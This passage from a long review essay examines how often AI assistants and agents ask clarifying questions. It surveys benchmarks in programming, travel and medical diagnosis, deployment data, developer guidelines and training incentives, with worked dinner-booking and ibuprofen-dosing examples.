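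The other results are weak evidence about timing. Context had too few cases, and the office tasks were so hard that agents with complete instructions solved at most 29% of any kind. Late answers did waste work on the office tasks, however. When the answer came at the 10% mark, every earlier action also appeared in the runs with complete instructions, but at the 90% mark, 22% of earlier actions did not. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so at most 22% were wasted.

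Gulati and colleagues also gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each on 100 office sessions with something missing. They warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
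| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The researchers' label for GPT-5.2, "over-clarifier", is odd because every task lacked a detail and the model asked nothing in nearly half of the sessions. Both models that asked questions asked them well after the start. The study can't show how much asking late hurt their results, because timing made little measurable difference on the office tasks.

### Programming tasks with and without the details

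Ambig-SWE, the test of programming agents by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, measures how much an agent gains from asking questions. It uses 500 bug reports in three conditions. In "Full", the agent gets the whole report. In "Hidden", it gets a vague summary and cannot ask questions. In "Interaction", it gets the summary and has to question a simulated user who has the full report and knows which files need changing.

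Asking questions let agents fix up to 74% more faults than in Hidden. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 then fixed up to 80% as many faults as they did with the full report (Full), compared with 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The 80% includes faults the models would have fixed without asking, so it overstates the share of the performance gap that they recovered, although the paper at one point describes it as that share. No model can have recovered more than about 63% of the gap. A model with both the 80% ratio and the 74% gain would have fixed 46% (0.80/1.74) as many faults in Hidden as in Full, and asking would have recovered 34 of the 54 points it lost.

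A stronger coding model did not make much better use of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 42% of the faults when it had to ask, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. That was only 61% of its success rate with the full report, which implies a full-report rate of about 69%.

In a separate experiment, agents received either a full report or a summary and could choose whether to ask. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

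| Model | Neutral wording: asks on incomplete / complete reports | Strong encouragement: asks on incomplete / complete reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models ever chose correctly whether to ask more than 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 needed a moderate level of encouragement to do so. Llama asked about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. Strong encouragement raised Claude Sonnet 4's d′ from 1.6 to 2.8, so the model became better at telling when information was missing as well as more willing to ask.

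These summaries should have been easy to recognize as incomplete, because they kept on average only 18% of the words in the original reports. Incomplete reports by real users tend to include more error messages and code. The test also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code for longer before asking would have counted as not asking.

The results also suggest that better agents gain little from asking for what they can find themselves, though the comparison isn't controlled because the models chose when to ask. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of faults when the simulated user told it which files to change and 38% when it had to find them in the code. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47% and 44%. Qwen 3 Coder did worse with the information (40% against 48%), often because it searched the code again anyway and used up its turns.

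### Travel plans with hidden preferences

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserBench*, test a task closer to the dinner. A simulated traveller needs some combination of flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, and has several hidden preferences about each. The traveller only hints at a preference, either when the agent asks about the right subject or after several turns without progress. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might say that they have a packed schedule and like to minimise time in transit. The agent can search a database that typically holds four suitable options for each item, ten that break a preference and five that are irrelevant.

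When the agent could make only one choice per item, GPT-4o found a suitable option 36% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33% and Claude Sonnet 4 32%. Picking at random from the 19 options would succeed about 21% of the time. The three models uncovered only 24% to 26% of the preferences by asking.

When the agent could offer several choices and the best one counted, GPT-4o's success rate doubled to 73%, although it now uncovered only 13% of the preferences by asking. It evidently did better by offering more options, not by learning what the traveller wanted, and that doesn't help when the agent has to make a single booking.

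Newer models still have trouble with ambiguous travel requests. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a profile of the traveller, so it has less to ask. At each turn the agent must produce an itinerary, ask for clarification or report that no plan is possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right kind of response on 85% of all turns, but on only 77% of the ambiguous requests in one set of scenarios. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on 75% of all turns, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, on 90%. Most turns call for an itinerary, so an agent that seldom asks can still score well overall. Even after the traveller had resolved the ambiguity, Gemini scored only 0.72 out of 1 for carrying out the latest request.

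Some preferences are hard to uncover by asking because the user doesn't yet know them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, describe a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept 3.3 if meals averaged under $30. They built a trade-off like this into each of 88 travel tasks. An agent could ask a simulated user questions or show it plans, receiving up to ten replies in total, and then rewrote the request for a separate planner.

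| What Gemini 3.6 Flash did before rewriting the request | Final plans the user would accept |
|---|---|
| Left the request as it was | 12% |
| Asked about preferences | 22% |
| Checked plans by itself | 19% |
| Showed one plan at a time from outside the request | 35% |
| Showed pairs of plans to test a possible trade-off | 26% |

Most of the improvement came early. One reaction to a single plan doubled the 12%, and acceptance stopped rising after about four replies. This supports showing the host two actual restaurants instead of asking for a price limit.

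The test favours that approach, though, because every task contains a trade-off that the user left out. It also counts a reaction to a whole plan the same as an answer to a question, whereas *Beyond Oracle Communication* assumes that a rejected proposal uses up twice as much patience as a question. When agents could choose their own approach, about three-quarters of their actions were questions or private checks, and only a tenth showed the user a plan. Even so, Gemini 3.6 Flash did about as well when it could choose (31% to 36%) as when it only showed plans, and the best systems, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 47%. Showing options seems useful alongside questions, but the evidence doesn't support dropping questions altogether.

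### How often a deployed agent stops to ask

The people in all these tests were simulated. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks got harder, but the agent's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

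Only some of the agent's stops concerned a gap in the request.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
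| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections must include some cases where Claude failed to notice missing information, but also ordinary errors that no question would have prevented. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and it used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions. The comparison with interruptions doesn't show that Claude asks enough, since people can interrupt only when they notice a problem. Experienced users let Claude work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate for new users.

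In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that checked with its user only before such actions would seldom have to ask. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where most mistakes are easy to undo, so the irreversible share could be much higher for an agent that sends invitations and pays deposits.

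### One message at the start or questions as they arise

As the section on the cost of questions showed, one message at the start saves interruptions but may include questions that turn out not to matter. To decide whether a particular question belongs in it, suppose that the question takes a seconds to answer, that there is a probability q that the agent will need the answer, and that a later interruption would cost the host another s seconds. Asking now costs a, and waiting costs q(a + s) on average, so the agent should ask now if

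q > a / (a + s).

Suppose a question about a deposit takes the host five seconds to answer. If the host is still in the chat and needs only five seconds to turn back to it, the agent should ask at the start only if there is more than a 50% chance that the restaurant will want a deposit. If the host has gone back to work and needs a minute to return, the threshold falls to 8%. It falls further if a delay might lose the table.

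The formula assumes that people can answer as well at the start as they can later, but with deposits they often can't. "How large a deposit would you accept?" is harder to answer than "This restaurant has a table at half past seven and asks for an £80 deposit. May I pay it?"

Some questions make sense only once another has been answered. In *ClarQ-LLM*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a customer who orders a pizza and garlic bread. The pepperoni pizza comes with a choice of sauce but the breakfast pizza doesn't, so the waiter should ask which pizza the customer wants before asking about sauce. In 144 of their 310 tasks (46%), at least one gap appeared only after an earlier answer. In the rest, every gap was visible from the customer's opening words. Students wrote these tasks, so the proportion may not match real requests, but most gaps in HiL-Bench also appeared only once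 work had begun.

Recent methods for programming agents differ on this point. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and other new models on 100 software projects with incomplete requirements, and has each agent finish its clarification first. *CONTRA* (2026) instead uses each answer to choose the next question or to stop. With a limit of five questions, it had a higher F1 score than three other methods on each of four programming agents. Part of that lead probably comes from keeping only questions whose possible answers would lead to programs that behave differently.

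For the dinner, a mixture of these approaches works best. The agent can start with one message that asks about allergies and says it is looking in Leeds for half past seven. It can then search, hold a table, and send the host two restaurants to choose between, with the price of each and any deposit. If the host chooses one that requires a deposit, the same reply can give permission to pay it, and the invitations can go out afterwards. This interrupts the host only twice, and the agent raises the deposit only if a restaurant requires one.

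## Asking for missing medical facts

People who ask for medical advice often don't know which facts affect the answer. Someone who asks how much ibuprofen she can take for a headache may describe the headache in detail, which doesn't change the limit, but not think to mention that she takes naproxen for a bad back. Doctors learn to take a history partly because patients seldom know what to report.

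### The same models with and without real users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy falls when people choose what to tell a model. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios of everyday illness and asked what kind of care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions led them to that choice. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the three models the complete scenarios and asked them the same questions.

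| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right level of care about as often as those with a model, and they were better at naming a relevant condition.

Participants in the experiment received the full scenario, including details that made no difference, and decided for themselves what to type. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In the other nine, the user never did.

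Omissions explain only part of the drop. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Conversations where the model never mentioned one, because of missing facts or misunderstanding, account for 26 percentage points of the loss. At least 34 more came from people leaving the condition out of their final answers after the model had mentioned it. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right, and users were not much better than chance at choosing among them. Better questions would have directly addressed less than half of the loss, although a model with more facts might also have offered fewer wrong conditions.

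Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated patients, which named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the people did. Their results on each scenario were also unrelated to the people's results. Both differences are reasons for caution about the medical tests below that use simulated patients. The three models in the experiment are also old, and none was instructed to interview the user.

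### Five ways of interviewing people about symptoms

A much larger study did compare ways of interviewing. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) offered users of the Fitbit health app a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant one of five sets of instructions, and 13,917 people completed a conversation with it about their own symptoms.

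| Style | Instructions to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Base | Respond as usual to health questions and list possible conditions |
| Fixed checklist | Get answers to eight set questions, then list five conditions |
| Flexible checklist | Gather the same facts in its own words, leaving out what does not apply |
| Free questioning, running list | Choose its own questions and show five possible conditions after each reply |
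| Free questioning, final list | Choose its own questions and list conditions only at the end |

In the last four styles, the assistant could ask at most two questions at a time, and the conversation was meant to take about six turns. The researchers later asked participants what a doctor or other professional had diagnosed. They counted the assistant as accurate if its five diagnoses included that one.

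All four questioning styles were significantly more accurate than the base style. The two checklists together reached 77.5% accuracy, and the two free styles together reached 72.1%. The paper reports an average lead of 27.57% over the base style but doesn't make clear whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. Assuming the groups were about the same size, the base style's accuracy was about 59% if the gain is relative and about 47% if it is in percentage points.

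Breda and Sunshine (2026), in a summary also titled *SymptomAI*, describe the base style as the way people use chatbots now. The base instructions did not forbid questions, so the study compares an assistant that must conduct an interview with one that can ask questions but does not have to.

Two of the published conversations show why that could matter. In one that clinicians rated poor, the user typed "Fatigue" and the assistant asked four questions at once. The user answered "Headache". The assistant asked five questions about the headache, but the user answered two of the earlier ones about fatigue, saying how long it had lasted and whether it interfered with daily activities. The assistant then stopped asking questions and gave general advice about tiredness. The correct diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition. In the other conversation, which clinicians rated highly,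 the assistant asked two or three things at a time over four messages and listed the correct diagnosis, a urinary infection, first.

### The fixed checklist against free questioning

The checklist is the closest thing to a large trial of recall-oriented asking. The assistant asks nearly everyone where the symptoms are, when they began, how bad they are, how often they occur, what makes them better or worse, what other conditions and risk factors the person has, and how the symptoms affect daily life. It skips a question only if the user has already answered it or it makes no sense, such as asking where on the body someone feels tired.

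Breda and colleagues found no significant difference between the checklists and free questioning, and conclude that the two perform similarly. But the gap of 5.4 points in favour of the checklists (p = 0.235) implies a 95% interval from about 4 points in favour of free questioning to about 14 points in favour of the checklists, so a checklist could be clearly better and is unlikely to be much worse.

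The study can't show whether the checklist's extra questions drove people away. Only about 35% of the 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation, and the paper does not report how many left under each style. The main accuracy figures come from 517 people who completed a conversation with enough information to assess and later reported a diagnosis. The checklist's score would therefore not have dropped even if its long list of questions had made half of its users give up. The researchers also didn't count unnecessary questions, so the trial measures the benefit of asking widely but not how many of the questions were needed.

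A checklist also works only for the decision it was written for. The eight questions are meant for diagnosis, but a user might instead ask how much ibuprofen she can take. The question about other conditions could reveal a kidney problem or a pregnancy, and the one about what helps could reveal that she has already taken some tablets. Answers to the other six would not change the limit, and none of the eight asks which medicines she regularly takes.

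Part of the limit on accuracy seems to come from the interview rather than the reasoning that follows it. Newer Gemini models given the finished conversations produced only slightly better diagnoses, and a stronger model can't use a fact that nobody asked for. Mistakes in the diagnoses that participants reported would also lower accuracy.

An assistant can combine the two approaches by keeping a list of what is missing and choosing its questions from it. Google's medical system AMIE does this. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), AMIE interviewed 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. During each interview, it updated a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of information gaps. Before giving its assessment, it repeated its understanding to the patient and invited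 corrections, which gave patients a chance to add something they had not thought to mention.

In 90% of cases, AMIE's list included the diagnosis in the patient's record eight weeks later. The study had no comparison group, so the result doesn't show how much the questions contributed. The patients were also paid volunteers, and a doctor was watching the conversation, so they were probably more willing to finish it than someone alone with a chatbot.

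### What each missing fact is worth

Some missing facts harm a diagnosis more than others. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) hid one kind of information at a time in 469 written cases from three medical test collections, then had Llama 3.3-70B give a diagnosis without asking any questions.

| Hidden information | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 19.8 |
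| Scans and other images | 16.6 |
| Symptoms | 7.2 |
| Physical examination | 7.1 |

A chatbot may need to know a user's symptoms, even though hiding them had only a small effect in these cases. The model could still see the laboratory results and scans, which someone typing at home usually doesn't have.

The researchers then built MedClarify, a system that asks for what is missing. It repeats four steps:

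1. A model lists possible diagnoses with its confidence in each, and the system combines these figures with those from the previous round.
2. It writes a question for each diagnosis, aiming to rule out the likeliest one or to support a less likely one, and adds one exploratory question.
3. It estimates how much the answer to each question would reduce its uncertainty, and asks the best one.
4. It adds the reply to the case and starts again, until it reaches a set limit.

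The third step uses information gain, adjusted so that confusing two closely related diseases counts as less uncertainty than confusing two unrelated ones. The system measures how closely two diseases are related by their positions in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

Suppose a patient has either one of two types of pneumonia, each with 40% probability, or a blood clot in the lung, with 20% probability. A question that separates the two pneumonias but gives no information about the clot would remove 0.80 bits of uncertainty. A question that separates the clot from both pneumonias would remove only 0.72 bits, so a system that maximises ordinary information gain would ask the first. If the system treats the two pneumonias as a single disease, the first question removes no uncertainty and the second still removes 0.72 bits. MedClarify discounts related diseases rather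 than merging them completely, which also shifts the choice towards the second question.

This brings information gain closer to the value of information, since related diseases often need similar treatment. But the two still differ, because the measure doesn't account for how dangerous a disease is. Ruling out a blood clot scores no higher than ruling out an equally likely and unrelated minor complaint.

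One of the paper's examples is a 50-year-old man who has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. MedClarify and a version of it that chose its questions without the calculation each asked ten questions. The version without the calculation asked about breathlessness, pulse, leg swelling and pain in the arm or jaw, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify also asked whether the pain spread to the back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

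When Wong and colleagues hid every kind of information at once, MedClarify was right 26.9 percentage points more often than a model that answered immediately. It was right only 5.7 points more often than a version that asked questions without the calculation, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from asking questions at all. MedClarify also asked slightly fewer questions than that version, 9.0 per case compared with 9.8.

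The gap between the two methods was larger when only one kind of information was missing. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the images hidden, MedClarify gained 23.7 points over answering immediately, while the simpler questioner gained less than one. With laboratory results hidden, MedClarify gained 11.5 points and the simpler questioner gained 1.7. Choosing the question well matters more when one particular fact is missing, because almost any sensible question helps when the assistant knows very little.

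These gains would be hard to reproduce in a chat at home, because the simulated patient could give blood test results or describe a scan from the record, while a real person may have had neither. In that case, the most useful result of asking may be advice to get the test.

### More questions and better coverage

*MediQ*, a 2024 benchmark, found that simply prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. The later studies don't contradict this, because they did more than tell models to ask. SymptomAI's prompts specified what to find out or how to proceed, and MedClarify calculated which question to ask.

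In newer tests, models are still less accurate when they have to gather the facts themselves. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then has up to 50 turns to question the patient and request examinations or tests, and the patient reveals only what the model asks about. Every model was less accurate this way than when it received the whole case at the start. Models that asked more specific questions did better, and weaker models closed much of the gap when they had the right questions.

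Ravenda and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to poor questions rather than weak medical reasoning. The benefit of better questions supports this explanation, but some of the loss may occur because models combine the answers badly, even when they ask for everything they need. Laban and Hayashi found that models did worse when information arrived over several turns, even if the user eventually supplied all of it.

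Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DiagTrace*, remove diagnosis from the test altogether. They tell the model what the patient has and ask it to recover the evidence from a published case report in at most 15 turns. These are the results on 225 cases:

| Model | Recorded facts recovered | Precision of requests | Turns used | Asked about treatment or medicines when the report covered them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
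| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.7% | 62.6% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.5% | 56.0% | 11.3 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 60.7% | 11.9 | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.1% | 62.3% | 10.3 | 24% |

GPT-4.1 mini used the fewest turns and recovered the fewest facts. Among the other models, using more turns did not mean recovering more facts. Kimi K2.5 recovered as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.5 fewer turns, with slightly better precision. On average, no model used all 15 turns, although each missed about a third of the facts or more.

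The last column is worrying for the ibuprofen user because the models requested information about treatment and medicines least. The category includes treatment given in hospital after the diagnosis, which a model might reasonably ignore when looking for evidence of disease. Even so, a model with this habit could easily fail to ask about naproxen.

Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed checklist on 16 of the cases, making the same requests in the same order for every patient. With equal numbers of turns, all four models recovered more facts than the checklist, by 2 to 21 percentage points, though the difference was statistically clear only for Gemini and Kimi. In SymptomAI, checklists did at least as well as free questioning, probably because the studies used different kinds of cases. The Fitbit users in SymptomAI mostly had everyday complaints, for which standard questions are a good guide,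 while the journals that supplied Wang and colleagues' cases tend to publish unusual ones in which the diagnosis depends on a particular test.

### Referring the case onward

When an assistant can't answer safely, referring the person to a professional may be better than continuing to ask questions. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models diagnose a patient, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a clinician. A model that asked then had to diagnose or refer. They tested each model on 50 synthetic patients, showing it 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the recorded evidence, which made 200 situations. They did not tell the model how much was hidden.

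Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra all chose the same action in only 63 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence. It still asked in 50% when it had all the evidence, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Qwen's two rates give a d′ of 0.84, so it was only moderately sensitive to how much evidence was missing.

Qwen's questions also brought little benefit. Yang and Wu compared the fact it chose to ask for with one picked at random from the same patient's hidden facts. Qwen was willing to diagnose in 68% of cases after getting the fact it chose and in 57% after a random fact, but its diagnoses were about equally accurate, at 65% and 67% respectively. When the two methods picked different facts, Qwen's choice led to a better result 16 times and a worse one 16 times. Extra information seems to have made the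 model readier to answer without making its answers more reliable, though the sample is small and the difference in readiness is uncertain.

To see what the third option added, the researchers had Qwen repeat the test with only two choices, diagnosing or abstaining.

| Result with two choices | Cases | What happened with three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 14 ended in a referral or a right diagnosis |
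| Right diagnosis | 105 | 43 no longer ended in a right diagnosis |
| Abstained | 63 | 15 ended in a right diagnosis |

Correct diagnoses fell from 105 to 78 overall, while the number of wrong ones hardly changed. Given these totals, 13 of the 14 avoided errors must have become referrals, so asking corrected only one of the 32 wrong diagnoses.

The test makes the third option look worse than it is. In 25 situations, Qwen asked for more information when the record contained nothing more. Yang and Wu counted these as unresolved and did not let the model go on to diagnose or refer. Up to 25 of the 43 lost diagnoses could have come from this rule. In practice, the assistant would learn that there was nothing else to report and could then answer.

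The researchers had no record of which patients should have seen a clinician, so the study can't show whether the referrals were right. Referrals are easier to judge when an assistant is giving dosing information. If the user says a listed warning applies to her, more questions in the chat would delay her without making the standard dose limit safe.

### Whether people will wait for an answer

Questions help only if people answer them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google in which 163 people in total talked to an assistant about their own health concerns. In the first, ten people tried one version that answered at once and another that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred the version that asked questions first. Some compared using it to talking to a doctor, and one was relieved not to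 have to work out how much to say.

In the second study, the assistant put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one in ten participants directly answered any. Participants generally liked long answers, but they didn't always notice the questions or think them necessary, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about. A good question can therefore go unanswered because of where the assistant places it.

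In response, the researchers put the conversation and its questions on the left and the best answer so far in a panel on the right. In a third study with 12 people, six preferred this layout and four preferred a single column, which they found simpler. Everyone wanted to see the answer so far from the start, without having to click a button.

The final study compared this "Wayfinding AI" with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of 130 people used both, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. People were more satisfied with its helpfulness, its questions, and how well it understood their goals and fitted their situation. Conversations about the cause of symptoms were longer with the Wayfinding AI (5.0 turns, compared with 3.3), but those about other health topics were not.

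Participants appreciated being asked, but when they compared the two assistants directly, they did not clearly favor either one for ease of use, efficiency or future use.

The randomised study also doesn't show that people will tolerate a delay, because the provisional answer was on the screen throughout. The evidence that they will comes from the ten-person study. Since the two assistants differed in both layout and behaviour, the comparison can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the panel. These findings are all opinions, and none of the four studies tested whether the advice was better.

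### Working through the ibuprofen request

For "How much ibuprofen can I take?", the assistant can sort the missing facts by what they would change.

| Missing fact | What it could change | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen or aspirin, a stomach ulcer, a kidney condition, pregnancy | Whether the standard limit applies at all | Ask first, in one question |
| Ibuprofen already taken today | How much is left | Ask in the same message |
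| Strength of the tablets | How many tablets make up the limit | Ask if she has already taken some, and otherwise give both limits |
| Whether she is under 12 | The dose | Say that the limit is for people aged 12 and over |
| Where it hurts | Nothing about the limit | Do not ask |

The assistant can cover the whole first row with one question, since a yes to any part of it means sending her to a pharmacist. If each of the five items independently applies to 2% of users, then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, would say yes to at least one. By the cost rule set out earlier, the question is easily worth half a minute.

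The list should name naproxen and aspirin, because a user asked about "interacting medicines" would not know which ones those are. It should also be short, because people who see a long list every time may dismiss it by habit, as doctors do with prescribing alerts. The NHS gives other reasons for caution, and for those the assistant should refer the user to the leaflet in the box.

Before she replies, the assistant can safely give the general rule if it states the exceptions first. It might say that anyone who has a listed condition or takes a listed medicine should check with a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. For others aged 12 and over, the usual maximum is 1,200 mg in 24 hours, including anything already taken, with at least four hours between doses. It can add that a single dose should be no more than two 200 mg tablets or one 400 mg tablet. This advice is correct whatever she answers,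 and she can use it even if she doesn't reply.

The assistant shouldn't yet tell her "You can take two now," because that is personal advice and could be wrong if she takes naproxen or had a dose an hour ago. A layout like Google's could show the general rule and its exceptions in the side panel, and show the personal advice only after she replies.

The message can then end with two questions: whether anything on the list applies to her, and how much ibuprofen she has taken in the last 24 hours and when. Suppose she replies that nothing on the list applies and that she had "a couple this morning". The strength now matters a good deal more than it did at the start. The number of tablets she has left today is

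1,200 / strength in mg − tablets already taken.

If "a couple" means two, she can take four more today if the tablets are 200 mg, but only one more if they are 400 mg. The assistant should confirm the number and ask what strength is printed on the box. If she has thrown the box away, it can tell her to take no more than one further tablet today, at least four hours after the last dose, because that is within the daily limit for either strength. If she had taken three and didn't know the strength, it should tell her to take no more today, because three 400 mg tablets are already the daily maximum.

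If she had taken nothing, the assistant would not need to ask which strength she had, because its first message already gave the limit for both. She could check the box and have her answer after one reply.

If she says something on the list applies, the assistant should stop trying to work out a dose. It can tell her not to take ibuprofen until she has spoken to a pharmacist, and suggest she tell the pharmacist what else she takes. If her reply shows she has already gone over the limit, the assistant should, before asking anything else, tell her to take no more and to get medical advice straight away.

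## How rules, prompts and training change how often models ask

To get a model to ask more or fewer questions, a developer can write a rule, add an instruction to its prompt, or train it. Written rules are the easiest for outsiders to inspect, but they affect a model only through prompts and training.

### What developers write down

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Under the 2025 editions, a model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the drawbacks of asking. If a request is reasonably clear, or one answer can cover its likely meanings, the model should answer and state its main assumptions. It should ask if the request is significantly unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. In a live chat, it should lean towards going ahead, for example by giving a partial answer before asking anything. Users and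 the businesses that deploy the model can request more or fewer questions.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. On long tasks that Claude does alone, waiting for a person can be slow, so Anthropic suggests asking the question and continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Both companies revise these documents, so later editions may differ.

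OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests set different thresholds for asking. The earlier cost rule, p × r × L > c, multiplies the chance of a wrong default by the loss. OpenAI's test instead prompts a question when either the request is very unclear or a mistake would be very serious. It might not prompt one about the dinner time, where the uncertainty and the loss are both moderate but their product is well above c. Anthropic's test for chat depends mainly on ambiguity, which is closer to p alone. "How much ibuprofen can I take?" has only one reading, so Anthropic's test wouldn't prompt a question about naproxen. OpenAI's would, because a mistake could be very serious. Claude might still ask, because Anthropic also tells it to consider needs that users haven't stated.

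Some system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat service gives its model, directly limit questions. In prompts published in 2025 for its Claude apps, Anthropic told the model to avoid asking more than one question per reply, and to try to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. An assistant under that limit couldn't end its first ibuprofen message with the two questions suggested in the section on medical facts. It should ask about other medicines and conditions first.

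Given these rules, some of the models with low ask rates on VagueBench may have been doing what their developers wanted. The test counts a reply as an answer if it answers first and adds an optional question at the end. That format is close to what both companies recommend for chat, though their rules don't justify leaving assumptions unstated.

### Instructions in the prompt

Researchers have tried prompts ranging from those that permit the model to ask questions, as in VagueBench, to those that require it to. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) includes a weak prompt that invites questions and a strong one in which the user warns that the request is probably incomplete and says the model must ask before answering. The strong prompt would mislead the model whenever the request was complete. As the section on measurement showed, simply permitting questions mostly moves a model's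 threshold for asking, while a prompt that gives a test for when to ask can sometimes improve its judgement.

A prompt can also change during a conversation. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) compared a fixed prompt that encouraged clarification with a method that learned from past conversations which of several prompts to use at each turn. The simulated users wanted recommendations for films, gifts or plants and revealed only some of their requirements. Both approaches gave users better results than the unmodified model when requests were incomplete, and about the same results when requests were complete. However, each simulated user had at most four requirements, far fewer than a real request might involve.

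### Why models may have learned not to ask

The leading explanation for why models ask too little is the way developers train them to be helpful. Human raters typically read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. The developer then trains the model to write replies like the ones raters preferred.

In the earlier example of a final booking "for eight", asking whether that meant people or o'clock had a higher expected score than booking at once. But a rater who sees only the next reply compares a finished booking with a question. If the rater gives the question no credit for the better booking it would lead to, the model learns to guess. The bias toward guessing is stronger if the rater doesn't notice the second meaning, because the guess then looks certain to be right.

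Herlihy and colleagues express the difference as two objectives. If θ is what the user wants, q the request, a a reply from the model and o a reply from the user, then training on single replies and training on conversations aim to maximize

single reply: E[U(θ, q, a)]
conversation: E[U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, …)].

In the first line, nothing that happens after the model's reply can affect the score. Raters may also want different things than users do. They have to guess what someone else's request meant, and some research suggests that they like longer and more detailed replies than users do.

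### Judging a question by what follows

If this explanation is right, letting raters see what a question leads to should help. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested that idea on factual questions for which several people had supplied answers. They treated each different answer as a simulated user who expected it. Their method compares possible replies as follows:

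1. The model writes some direct answers and some clarifying questions.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question.
3. The model uses that reply to give the user a final answer.
4. The score of a direct answer or a clarifying question is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected.
5. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tie, the direct answer wins.

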